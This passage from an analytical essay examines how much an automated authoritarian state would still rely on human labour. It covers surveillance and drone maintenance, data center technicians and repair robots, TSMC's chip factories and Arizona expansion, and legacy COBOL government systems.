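Cameras need far less attention per machine. Weber puts the number in China at 700 million, one for every two citizens. If each needs a visit every five years, and a technician makes eight visits a day for 220 days a year, the cameras require about 80,000 technicians, or one for every 8,800 cameras. If all the technicians stopped work, only 18 percent of the cameras would fail in the first year, and other cameras would cover many of the gaps. The technicians would therefore have little leverage despite their number. Mobile phones require even less work from the government, because the people it tracks buy them,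 charge them and have them repaired.

Weber expects the regime to remain vulnerable even with better maintenance, because its leaders make mistakes and people behave unpredictably. In 2024, tens of thousands of students took up night rides to the city of Kaifeng, and the rides' popularity still surprised officials who had watched the students for weeks with drones and cameras.

### How fleets need fewer people

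Electrek reports that Waymo's new car, the Ojai, has 42 percent fewer sensors than the previous generation. If each sensor is as reliable as before, sensor failures per car will also fall by 42 percent.

Standard parts and swappable modules reduce both the skill and the time that repairs take. In a fleet of 100,000 patrol drones that each break down every 100 days on average, 1,000 fail every day. If a mechanic takes two hours to repair one, the fleet needs 250 mechanics a day working eight-hour shifts. If an untrained worker can instead replace the faulty module in five minutes, ten or eleven workers a day are enough. Experts can repair the modules later in a central workshop. China's police may find it difficult to standardize parts and modules, because cities and provinces have bought equipment from different firms. Weber describes this as a problem of incompatible data, but incompatible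 equipment would also require more kinds of spare parts.

Large fleets can manage with fewer remote helpers per machine. A common rule for staffing call centers is

staff on duty ≈ L + 2√L

where *L* is the number of people who would be busy on average. A small fleet that keeps 4 agents busy needs 8 on duty to cope with chance peaks. A fleet 100 times as large keeps 400 busy and needs 440, only 55 times as many. The rule assumes that requests are independent of one another, so it would not have saved Waymo in the blackout.

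### Throwing machines away

A government could do without most repairs if its machines were cheap enough to discard. The drone fleet above would no longer need its 250 mechanics, but factories would have to supply 1,000 new drones a day. If assembling one took a worker an hour, they would need 125 assembly workers a day, plus everyone who made the parts. These workers would be in a few buildings, where the police could guard them more easily than mechanics in hundreds of depots. But a strike or fire in one of those buildings could affect the whole country.

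The fleet would shrink faster if supplies stopped. Without repairs or new drones, half of it would be gone after 69 days. Replacing every loss for 90 days would require a reserve of 90,000 drones, almost as many as in the fleet. With mechanics and a stock of common parts, the government could keep most of the fleet flying through the same interruption.

Discarding broken drones also wastes parts that still work. If one of a drone's four motors fails, a mechanic needs one new motor to repair the drone. Replacing the whole drone takes four motors, along with a battery, a camera and a set of chips. At 1,000 such failures a day, the government would need 4,000 motors a day instead of 1,000.

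The supply chain for such machines may cross borders. The Chinese company Zeekr builds the base vehicle for Waymo's Ojai, and Magna installs Waymo's equipment in Mesa, Arizona. Waymo can therefore have American mechanics maintain its cars and still depend on a Chinese factory for new ones. China has its own car and drone factories, which gives its government more control over assembly, but it would still need foreign suppliers for any parts those factories import.

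Job forecasts for the industry show the importance of production. A 2024 study by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, cited by Burleigh, projected that about 190 workers would be needed to build and service every 1,000 driverless cars added each year. For 9 million cars over 15 years, that comes to 114,000 jobs. If all the cars stayed in service, there would be about 13 workers per 1,000 cars by the end. If each lasted only five years, 3 million would be in service at a time, and the same workforce would amount to 38 per 1,000, because most new cars would replace worn-out ones.

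## Data centers: technicians and repair robots

An automated state would depend heavily on data centers, since most of its AI would run there. A broken server can't take itself to a mechanic as a driverless car can, so a technician has to come to it. The technician doesn't have to go far, because each building holds thousands of servers.

### What technicians do all week

Google's job notice *Data Center Technician II, Engineering Field Services* lists installing, testing and troubleshooting servers and network equipment, and moving racks by hand on a typical day. Amazon advertises for technicians who can also respond to service interruptions and call in senior colleagues when necessary. Other staff, called critical facilities engineers, look after the chillers, generators and backup batteries, according to Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job*.

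Many repairs follow a fixed order. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe how Microsoft's technicians deal with a faulty network link:

1. They unplug the transceiver, a small device that connects a cable to a machine, wait a few seconds and plug it back in. This "reseating" works surprisingly often.
2. If the fault returns, they clean the transceiver and the end of the optical cable. A fast link can have eight fibers in one cable, and the technician has to inspect each of them.
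3. If that fails, they replace the transceiver and eventually the cable, which usually means laying new fiber beside and above the racks.
4. As a last resort, they replace the network card or switch.

Most repairs happen within days, and urgent ones within hours. Technicians can also cause new faults, because moving one cable may disturb its neighbors.

Working out which part to reseat can take a lot of skill, although the reseating itself is easy. An AI server has more than 100 replaceable parts. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google has automated much of this diagnosis. Software takes a faulty machine offline and tests it for many hours. A neural network then combines the results with a map of how the parts connect to identify those most likely to be at fault. A technician makes the repair the system prescribes, and the machine goes back for more tests.

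The network learned from faults that experts had labeled and from records of past repairs, each of which ended when the machine passed its tests. More than 95 percent of the parts it flags are faulty, and it finds more than 95 percent of the faulty parts. Compared with Google's earlier hand-written rules, it cut downtime by 18.3 percent on machines with GPUs and 16.1 percent on machines with Google's own AI chips. In a fleet where 200 GPU machines are usually down, about 37 more would be running.

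Google's technicians already work in the way that Davidson and Hadshar expect to become common, with AI choosing the repair and a person doing it. Experts still diagnose machines that stay broken after repeated repair attempts, and they spend many months labeling faults for each new type of machine.

### How many people run a data center

Far more people build a data center than run it. The following figures are mostly company plans and come from Quartz (2026), Built In and Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* (2026).

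| Site | Builders | Permanent staff | Builders per permanent worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 4,000 at the peak | 57, the minimum in the contract | 70 |
| Meta's Hyperion, Louisiana | 5,000 to 7,500 | 500 to 1,000 | 7.5 to 10 |
| Google, Kansas City | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |
| Microsoft, Wisconsin (two centers) | Over 3,000 | About 800 | About 4 |
| Microsoft, La Porte, Indiana | 2,000 | Up to 600 | About 3 |

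Google's Kansas City campus needs 0.4 permanent workers per megawatt of its 500-megawatt design capacity. The minimum at Abilene, a one-gigawatt site, is 0.06 workers per megawatt. However, Quartz reports that another of the site's developers plans to hire more than 100 people, and that optimistic projections reach the low hundreds.

Data centers employ contractors as well as permanent staff. A 2024 review for Virginia's legislature, cited by George Mason University (2026), found about 50 workers per site, half of them contractors. The highest estimate comes from Oracle. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, its senior vice president Josh Pitcock (2026) writes that more than a thousand people typically work at each site as operations begin and grow. Oracle has an interest in promising jobs to the towns that host its centers, and its figure may include people who are still expanding the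 sites.

At 0.4 workers per megawatt, a state with 10,000 megawatts of data centers would need 4,000 people to run them. A ruler could vet that many, pay them well and house them on site.

### The shortage of builders

Construction needs much more labor than operation. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates that each megawatt takes about 5 person-years for the data center and 6 for the power plant that supplies it. A one-gigawatt center with its own power plant would take 11,000 person-years to build. At Google's staffing level, 400 people would run the center, so construction would use as much labor as 27 years of operation. Building the center alone would take 1.8 million hours of electricians' work, or about 900 electricians for a year.

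Such workers are scarce in the United States. Even in its low scenario, CSIS expects the country to need about 63,000 more skilled workers than ordinary growth would require. The labor market firm Chmura cites an industry estimate that American construction as a whole needed to attract 349,000 additional workers in 2026.

Robots have begun to do some of the simplest construction work. According to eWeek's *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*, ten machines are driving nearly 1,000 steel beams a day into the ground at a solar site that will help power Meta's Hyperion data center. The machines repeat one movement in a marked-off field, whereas electricians inside the data center have to route and connect thousands of cables.

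Builders could use their scarcity to delay a ruler's next data center. They would have much less power over one that was already running.

### Meta's robot trials

In August 2026 WIRED published an investigation into Meta's attempts to automate technicians' physical work. It was based on interviews with current and former Meta workers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes the findings.

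| Machine | Task | Site | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-armed robots from Watney Robotics | Swapping network cables | Altoona, Iowa | On trial since June 2025 |
| Robots from ABB | Reseating components | Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio | On trial |
| A Kinova Gen3 arm | Switching servers off and on | Not reported | On trial |
| A simple button-pusher | Restarting Mac Minis and similar computers | Not reported | Not reported |
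| Mobile robots | Moving heavy racks and tracking inventory | Several | In operation |

The Watney robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Even the inventory robots, which have an easier job, can have difficulty at corners and around cables. Their grayscale cameras cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one, they lose time recharging, and workers have to move some machines between buildings by hand.

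A color camera would solve one of these problems cheaply, but cabling is harder. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots are not equipped for the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are built for AI. The robots may be least useful for the machines that an automated state would need most. Helen Oleynikova, chief executive of Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the industry had produced many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution."

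One Meta worker estimated that a cable-swapping robot could eventually remove up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles if it succeeds, but the robot does not yet work well enough. Staff numbers might also fall by less than the workload. If robots took over 80 percent of the work of 20 technicians, the remaining work would occupy four people, but keeping one technician on site at all hours takes five, and keeping two there takes ten.

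Meta replied that it needs more skilled workers and pointed to training programs meant to produce thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. People in these trades build data centers and maintain their power and cooling. Meta could hire many more of them and still need fewer people to swap cables, so its reply does not contradict the worker's estimate.

Sheera (2026) reports in *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* that workers fear robots will soon replace them. Technicians in a dictatorship who expected this would have a reason to make their demands while the ruler still needed them.

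### What other companies are building

Data Center Dynamics reports that Google has shown video of robots handling hard drives and equipment, and is particularly interested in using robots for GPU racks, which are much heavier than ordinary ones. Google's *Principal Hardware Robotics Engineer, Data Centers* (2026) is a job advertisement for someone to lead work on robots that install, repair and eventually remove hardware. Experience with teleoperation and humanoid robots is an advantage. Amazon's *Senior Robotics Engineer, Datacenter Robotic Products & Services* (2026) advertises for someone to deploy robots across its data centers. These advertisements are evidence of the companies' plans, but not of what their robots can do.

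In work published by Microsoft, Hong and colleagues built one robot that reaches between cables, gently pushes them aside and pulls out a transceiver. A second robot detaches the cable, inspects both parts, cleans them and puts them back together. The second robot can inspect eight fibers in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole job takes a few minutes. If it can't get a part clean, it calls for human help. The two robots can do reseating and cleaning, the first two steps in Microsoft's repair order, but they can't lay a new cable.

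At the chipmaker Analog Devices, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, trained a robot arm to do a similar job: unplug an optical cable, brush its end on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. With about 100 demonstrations of each phase and two cameras, the best version succeeded in 76 percent of 48 trials. With only a camera on its wrist, the robot succeeded 36 percent of the time.

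The other ports on the test board were empty because the robot's two-finger gripper was too clumsy to work among neighboring cables. In a real rack, the gaps between cables can be less than a millimeter. A robot that failed a quarter of the time would also create work, since any cable it unplugged for routine cleaning and could not plug back in would be a new fault.

### Designing the building for robots

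Engineers could make these jobs easier by changing the data center. Hong and colleagues found that the variety of parts was one of their biggest difficulties. Large data centers contain dozens of transceiver designs. The electrical contacts are standard, but the end that a technician grips varies in shape, color and stiffness. A standard handle would let one gripper grip all of them.

Hong and colleagues also doubt that humanoid robots suit the work. Technicians struggle to get their fingers between tightly packed cables and to lift out heavy equipment at head height, so a machine with human hands would have the same trouble. The researchers prefer many small robots that share parts and move along the racks. If robots did every repair, designers could pack the halls more tightly, and the remaining staff could oversee the work from elsewhere on the site. In 2024 the researchers thought this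 was many years away. They also warned against turning today's technicians into technicians for the robots.

Designers of data centers in orbit have to go further because a technician can't easily visit. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes putting processors, storage and transceivers into cartridges. A simple machine, like those that fetch tapes in automated archives, would pull out a failed cartridge, store it, insert a new one and test the connections. It would need far less dexterity than a robot that had to open a server and find a loose cable. Large parts such as radiators and solar panels would still need a big external arm or a visiting spacecraft.

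A government could use similar cartridges on the ground. It would soon have a chance to introduce them, because AI Impacts estimates that data center chips wear out after about five to seven years. Each replacement could bring in servers that are easier for robots to handle, although the building's wiring and pipes would last much longer.

### Leaving broken machines where they are

The alternative is to install spare servers and repair nothing. Microsoft tested this in Project Natick by sinking a sealed steel tube with 864 servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands in spring 2018 and raising it two years later. Eight servers had failed, according to ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*. Microsoft's *Project Natick* puts the failure rate at one-eighth that of a comparison group on land. With only eight failures, chance could have affected this ratio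 a lot, and the true rate might be anywhere from about a quarter to an eighteenth of the rate on land.

Researchers at Microsoft suspected two main causes. They had filled the tube with nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and nobody was inside to bump into the equipment. If they are right, people and air cause some of the work that technicians do in ordinary data centers.

In the design Microsoft had in mind, operators would take failed servers offline and replace all servers about every five years. The table gives estimates of how many spares this would require. For AI servers, the estimates use a failure rate of 2 percent a month, the lower of the IBM rates given earlier.

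| Servers | Still working after five years | Needed at the start to have 10,000 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Natick | 98% | 10,200 |
| Similar servers on land | 82% | 12,100 |
| AI servers | 30% | 33,600 |
| AI servers, if sealing cut failures as much as at Natick | 86% | 11,600 |

For ordinary servers, a ruler could do without repairs by buying a fifth more machines. For AI servers, the cost depends on whether sealing them reduces failures as much as it did in Microsoft's Project Natick, and nobody has shown that it does. GPUs may fail for reasons that have little to do with air or clumsy technicians. Spares also help less when one failure can idle a whole group of GPUs, and Hong and colleagues note that a spare for every network link would be too expensive and use too much energy.

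A sealed center would still need people to install and remove it. Natick's crew needed a barge, winches and calm seas, and took a full day to lower the tube and another to raise it. But a ruler could schedule such work years ahead and bring in a crew under guard. Microsoft said in 2024 that the project was no longer active, so the evidence from it is still limited to a successful experiment with one tube.

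### High voltage, leaks and fires

Operators can safely abandon a broken server because it usually does no harm to the others. But a failed transformer can cut power to thousands of servers, leaking coolant can ruin working equipment, and a fire can spread through a hall. Someone has to deal with these problems even in a center with plenty of spare servers.

Automatic systems can limit the damage. Circuit breakers disconnect a short circuit, leak sensors close valves, and extinguishing systems put out small fires. Backup transformers and pumps can keep the center running for a while, but somebody still has to repair the ones they replaced.

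The repairs themselves are hard to standardize. Before electricians work on high-voltage equipment, they have to disconnect it, make sure nobody can switch it back on, check that no voltage remains and ground it. Replacing a transformer can mean moving many tons of equipment. After a leak, somebody has to find the source, which may be behind a wall or under a floor, and decide which wet machines are safe to restart. After a fire, somebody has to decide which smoke-damaged machines are safe to restart. Robots would have few recordings of such events to learn from, and each building is different. Automating high-voltage work would still be attractive, because a mistake could destroy a robot instead of killing an electrician.

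These jobs are also more urgent than most server repairs. If cooling stops, densely packed AI servers can overheat within minutes unless software shuts them down. Facilities engineers could therefore do more damage by walking out than the technicians who swap cables, although backup equipment might keep the center running until something else broke. A ruler who had automated every server repair would still need electricians and plumbers on call, and would have to compete for them with the builders of new data centers.

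## Chip factories and the engineers who keep them running

A government that leaves broken servers in place still has to replace them every few years, so it depends on chip factories. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) owns the leading ones. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) puts Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for advanced chips at over 90 percent.

A factory builds chips in layers on a wafer, a round slice of silicon about 30 centimeters across. For each layer, machines deposit a film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away what is not needed, and clean and measure the result. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps and about three months.

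### What runs without people

Overhead vehicles carry sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine, and at TSMC the transport system links several factories. AI helps to decide which wafers go to which machine next. Software also adjusts the machines, which drift as their parts wear. Suppose an etching machine has to remove 100 nanometers of material and normally removes 2 nanometers a second, so it runs for 50 seconds. A controller can correct for drift as follows:

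1. An instrument finds that the machine removed only 96 nanometers in 50 seconds, or 1.92 a second.
2. The controller combines this rate with its old estimate, since a single measurement may be off. If the new measurement has a weight of 0.3, the new estimate is 0.3 × 1.92 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.976.
3. The controller sets the next run to 100 ÷ 1.976 = 50.6 seconds.

TSMC also uses neural networks to estimate the results of unmeasured production steps, and computer vision to look for defects. In 2021 one of its executives said that each plant had 2,000 to 5,000 machines and that AI handled all production and machine adjustment for its newest process (Zafar, *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*).

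### Who still had to come to work

The same executive said that only equipment engineers had to be in the plants during the COVID-19 pandemic, while others could oversee production from elsewhere in Taiwan or even from the United States. Zafar relies on a Taiwanese newspaper's account of the speech, and the claim covers only who could stay away. TSMC introduced voluntary remote work in March 2020 but did not disclose how many of its more than 40,000 workers in Taiwan had arranged it (Taipei Times (2020)). Other companies in the industry kept more people on site. During a later lockdown in Shanghai, the wafer maker Wafer Works let employees enter its plant but not leave, and gave them food and beds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor Workers Spend Four Days Locked in at Work During Lockdown*.

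Equipment engineers install machines, replace worn parts and find out why a machine has stopped. Process engineers choose the settings, and yield engineers try to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a batch has dead chips in a ring near the edge of each wafer. Software compares the wafers' histories and finds that nearly all the bad wafers went through the same etching chamber. Most of the search happens on a screen like this, but somebody then has to open the chamber, find the flaking part and replace it.

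Yield depends on how many defects there are and how large the chip is. If defects fall at random,

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 90 percent of chips work if each covers 1 square centimeter, but only 45 percent work if each covers 8, about the size of a large AI chip. Halving the defects would raise the share of large chips that work to 67 percent, so the factory would get about 50 percent more working AI chips from the same wafers.

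TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025: 44,690 professionals, 24,917 technicians, 11,368 assistant engineers and clerical staff, and 9,582 managers. Automation has not stopped it from hiring, and in a year the number of professionals grew by 10 percent and technicians by 2 percent. The headcount includes researchers and office staff, so it overstates how many people are needed to keep existing factories running, but it also leaves out the engineers from the toolmakers who work in TSMC's plants.

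Some chip factory workers would be much easier to replace than others. TSMC does not require its technicians in Arizona to have a college degree. But it bases its training policy on the assumption that employees learn 70 percent of what they need from experience, 20 percent from feedback and guidance, and only 10 percent from courses.

### Moving a factory to Arizona

If much of this skill exists only in people, a company should have trouble moving a process to a place where few people have it. TSMC had this trouble at WaferTech, a joint venture it founded in Washington State in 1996. According to Patel and colleagues, the plant took four years to start running normally, and its profit margins stayed 20 to 25 percent below those of TSMC's Taiwanese plants on the same products.

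TSMC decided in 2020 to build a factory in Phoenix, Arizona. By October 2021, over a hundred engineers hired in the United States had arrived in Taiwan for training (TSMC), which lasted a year and a half, according to Wccftech. In July 2023 the company postponed production from 2024 to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a lack of workers who could install the equipment, and Quartz cited a report that more than 500 experienced workers would come from Taiwan to help. Aaron Butler, an Arizona union leader, replied that local workers were fully qualified and that TSMC wanted an excuse to bring in cheaper labor (FTV News' *TSMC under fire for blaming Arizona delays on skills deficit*).

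The plant also had conflicts over management. By April 2024 about half of its 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan, according to a Rest of World report that Gruber (2024) quotes. American engineers complained of rigid hierarchies, and Taiwanese veterans thought the Americans lacked dedication. Some of the trouble that looked like missing know-how may therefore have come from disagreement about how to work.

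Volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, close to the original date. That October, the head of TSMC Arizona said that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues urge caution because Taiwan had already spent more than two years perfecting the process, and because Arizona was mostly making chips of around 1 square centimeter, while a Taiwanese plant was making Nvidia chips almost eight times as large. By the formula above, the size difference alone could account for far more than four points. Still, the City of Phoenix describes the yields as comparable to Taiwan's, and the plant made a profit of $514 million in 2025, its first full year of mass production (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026)). In 2026 it is making more than 100 million chips for Apple,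 according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

TSMC transferred the know-how to the plant within about four years of deciding to build it, but about 1,100 experienced people, a little over 1 percent of its workforce, moved there too. The company never tried to start the plant without them, so nobody knows how many it needed.

More than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers in Arizona are nearing the end of three-year postings, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026). Their departure would be a better test of whether the American workers have learned the job. If the engineers go home and yields hold, they will have. If TSMC has to extend the postings, some of the skill probably hasn't transferred yet, though a general shortage of workers could also be the reason. A manager at the site has said that the plant cannot keep relying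 on people from Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona struggles to overcome vast differences*.

Engineers also have to start part of their learning over with each new process. Wccftech reports that Arizona engineers were going back to Taiwan to study the next two process generations. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona factory in 2025 but does not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027, because it still has to install the machines and get them to make usable chips consistently. Construction has become faster with practice. TrendForce puts the time to build an American factory at 1.5 to 2 years, down from about three for the first.

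### Copying what nobody fully understands

Intel developed a method called "Copy Exactly" for moving a process between its own factories. Engineers at the new site copy everything that might affect the chips, including machine models, settings, pipe lengths and cleaning routines, even when nobody knows whether a detail matters. They then compare the two factories in stages:

1. They check the physical inputs, such as temperatures, pressures and the purity of gases.
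2. They compare measurements of the wafers after each step.
3. They compare electrical tests of the finished wafers.
4. They compare yield and reliability.

When engineers find a mismatch at any stage, they go back and look for a difference they missed. The scientists who failed to copy a working laser had a similar problem, because they did not know that the position of one capacitor mattered. Suppose 20 unnoticed details all have to be right. If engineers get each one right 80 percent of the time by their own judgment, they will get all 20 right about 1 percent of the time. If they copy every detail and succeed with each 99 percent of the time, the chance rises to 82 percent.

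TSMC's experience in Arizona shows what can happen when a company copies its factories but leaves out a part. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but in Arizona it left the gas supply to an outside firm, Linde. According to Patel and colleagues, an outage at Linde's facility sent impure gas into the factory and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. TSMC's own system might have failed too, but the company's engineers would have known that system better.

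Copying a factory reduces the need to understand its process, which should appeal to a ruler short of experts. But it works only if there is a factory to copy, its owner cooperates and the same machines are for sale. Intel also trained engineers at the original site before they started up the new one. A copied factory still breaks down in new ways, so someone has to understand it well enough to repair it.

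### Machines that come with foreign engineers

No chipmaker builds all its own machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and makes its light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. ASML also sells service. Its field engineers work in or near customers' factories, supported by specialists in the Netherlands and a worldwide stock of spare parts.

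The availability formula shows how much this support matters. If a machine runs for 300 hours between failures and an engineer with the right part can fix it in 10 hours, it is available 97 percent of the time. If the part takes ten more days to arrive, availability falls to 55 percent. Lithography machines are so expensive that factories buy few spares, and every wafer has to pass through them many times.

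Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines in Taiwan remotely if China invaded, so ASML may not have to withdraw its engineers to stop the machines. An occupying army could then control the factory and all its workers but still be unable to make advanced chips.

Chip factories also depend on their suppliers of materials. Three suppliers accounted for 55 percent of TSMC's procurement spending in 2025. A senior executive credits the company's success partly to having everything it needs within an hour's reach in Taiwan. As of December 2025, most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had not yet set up facilities in Arizona, according to Patel and colleagues.

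### When American engineers left Chinese factories

On October 7, 2022, the US government barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China without a license. Within about a week, the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research had pulled their staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese memory-chip maker, and stopped servicing machines they had already installed. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers.

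China's chip factories kept running. In September 2023 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that a new Huawei phone contained an advanced processor made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. China cannot buy EUV lithography machines, so SMIC had used older machines to print the finest layers in several passes. In early 2025 TechInsights found a YMTC memory chip with about 270 working layers, up from 232 in 2022. SMIC's revenue fell by 13 percent in 2023, during an industry-wide slump, and rose by 27 percent in 2024.

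This is strong evidence against the idea that a chip factory collapses as soon as foreign experts leave. But the Chinese factories lost only some of their expert help. Their own engineers stayed, ASML's non-American staff could still service many machines, and the American rule on personnel did not apply to Japanese toolmakers. The factories had also stockpiled parts. The damage from losing American experts is hard to measure because the same rules stopped the factories from buying many new machines. YMTC reportedly cut jobs and delayed an expansion, but either the loss of experts or the limits on new machines could explain that.

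Foreign engineers probably have more leverage while they are installing a factory than after they have taught others to run it. Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese memory maker, lost its American suppliers and its Taiwanese partner's help in 2018, before it had begun mass production, and its plans stalled. YMTC and SMIC, by contrast, already had working production lines and people who had run them for years.

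China is also trying to replace the foreign toolmakers and end its dependence on their experts, but this effort has relied on people who used to work for one of them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

### If every chip worker vanished

In Lee's thought experiment, which is much more extreme than any of these cases, every chip worker vanishes and only the machines and textbooks remain. He guessed that a restart could take decades because thousands of people in Taiwan know things as specific as which settings one machine needs to avoid one problem (Cotra and Lee). Patel and colleagues also say that restoring advanced chipmaking from zero would take decades, but don't show how they arrived at this.

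Much more than textbooks would remain, however. The controllers would still hold the settings for each machine and years of measurements. TSMC employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, more than 50,000 a year. Many may be minor, but an employee has recorded each one. The newcomers would have trouble knowing which of these records mattered when a machine did something unexpected.

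The newcomers would also have to wait for results. If 40 problems showed up only in finished chips and each production run took three months, solving one problem per run would take ten years. Solving five per run would take two. They could test short sequences of steps in days, but they would still have to restart the companies that make the machines, chemicals and spare parts. Lee's estimate of decades is plausible if those delays come one after another.

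Cotra first replied that AI will already have learned this work, because automating it is profitable. Lee doubted the motive. Replacing the staff would save thousands of salaries, but he asked whether the factories would run much faster without people. Cotra answered that the profit would come mainly from building more factories, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. TSMC's experience in Arizona supports her, because the company reports labor shortages and visa delays among its main problems there. TSMC is combining generative AI with its engineers' knowledge to detect problems in its processes, and it uses wearable devices so that distant teams can work together. The devices could also record repairs, although TSMC does not say it uses them for this.

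The evidence is weaker for hands-on repair, the work that kept equipment engineers in the plants during the pandemic. A ruler elsewhere also could not simply train an AI on TSMC's process data or the toolmakers' machine designs, because the companies guard both. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, added that there may be less incentive to automate the many suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do much of that work, so her reply depends on robots that don't exist yet.

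Her second reply was that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the work by experiment. SMIC's processor shows that experienced engineers in a working factory can work out a difficult process without the best machines or full foreign support. No case yet shows an AI or a group of newcomers doing so from records alone. A more capable AI might need fewer experiments, but each wafer would still take weeks or months to process.

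Cotra's first reply therefore has better support than her second, at least for factories that already exist. Either could help a ruler without succeeding completely, because a ruler would rarely lose every expert at once. A government that kept a tenth of its chip engineers could have them teach newcomers and correct an AI's mistakes.

A strike would still stop a factory quickly. If each machine ran for ten days on average between faults that needed a person, half would be down after a week without repairs, and output would probably fall faster because each wafer has to go through many different machines. But the government's data centers would keep running on the chips they already had. Within days, chip engineers could halt the government's plans to expand, but their strike might take years to have much effect on its existing AI systems.

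## Old government software and the programmers who understand it

A government can put off buying new chips, but it has to pay its pensioners and soldiers every month. Many governments make these payments with legacy systems, old software that an organization still relies on and finds hard to replace. The programmers who understand these systems are retiring. A ruler with a fully automated army might therefore still depend on a few elderly people who know how the payroll software works.

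### What the old programs do

Much of this software is written in COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language), a programming language from around 1960. Its designers wanted managers to be able to read it, so a typical line is SUBTRACT DEDUCTION FROM GROSS-PAY GIVING NET-PAY. COBOL suits governments because it works through millions of records in order and calculates money in exact decimals. Large COBOL systems usually run on mainframes, big computers built to process many transactions without stopping.

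The US Social Security Administration has more than 60 million lines of COBOL, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration's software* (2025). The central system at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Individual Master File, holds individuals' official tax accounts. It is about 60 years old and combines COBOL with assembly language, which is specific to one type of processor. Virtually all other IRS systems depend on its output, according to the Government Accountability Office's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). Over 60,000 employees a day use a program that fetches records from the master files and posts changes back, according to the Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*.

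Tax and benefit laws leave some details for programmers to settle, such as how to round an amount or what to do when a person has two birth dates on file. When legislators amend the law or courts order exceptions, programmers add each change to the code, often in a hurry. After 40 years the manuals may be out of date, and the officials who asked for the changes may be dead. The program is then the only complete record of the rules the government applies. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) gives the example of insurance software containing rules on deductibles that nobody has written down anywhere else.

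Unlike a mechanic's feel for a bearing, which may exist only in the mechanic, an old benefit rule is written down as code, though the reason for it is usually missing.

### What the auditors found

In July 2025, GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* identified the 11 federal systems most in need of modernization. They were 23 to 60 years old, averaging 41. Eight used outdated languages, seven had known security weaknesses, and only three had complete modernization plans. Both of the Treasury's systems ran on COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer people can maintain. Federal agencies spend over $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80 percent of it on running and maintaining existing systems.

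Replacing these systems takes a long time. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten critical systems that GAO listed in 2019. The other seven cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to operate, FedScoop reported. The IRS began replacing the Individual Master File in 2009 and had spent $2 billion on the project by September 2024. At that point it planned to finish in fiscal year 2028, and one milestone had already slipped by nine years. In March 2025 the agency paused all its modernization programs to reconsider its priorities. Pennsylvania began upgrading its unemployment system in 2006. WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language* describes the result in 2017 as an over-budget failure that had cost $350 million.

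The rules keep changing during the work. If a random 5 percent of them change each year, about 40 percent will have changed at least once by the end of a ten-year project, and the builders will have to redo finished work.

Old systems can keep running while an agency loses staff. Before the 2026 filing season, the IRS lost experienced staff who bought its technology, which delayed updates to the systems that process paper returns. Paper returns took longer, but the agency still processed about 98 percent of the 177 million returns it received, according to MeriTalk's report on a GAO audit. GAO also found that callers waited an average of eight minutes, up from three. This case is weak evidence about losing programmers, because GAO attributed the delays to the loss of purchasing staff.

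### New Jersey's appeal for programmers

In the spring of 2020, a shortage of COBOL programmers became national news. New claims for unemployment benefits in New Jersey rose from about 7,900 in the first week of March to nearly 214,000 a week by the end of the month, according to New Jersey 101.5's *How NJ Cleaned Up its Unemployment Mess Since COVID*. The state's unemployment system crashed, phone lines jammed and payments came late. On April 4 Governor Phil Murphy appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL (The Register, 2020). Colorado had only one programmer working full time on its system and Rhode Island had three, according to My TechDecisions.

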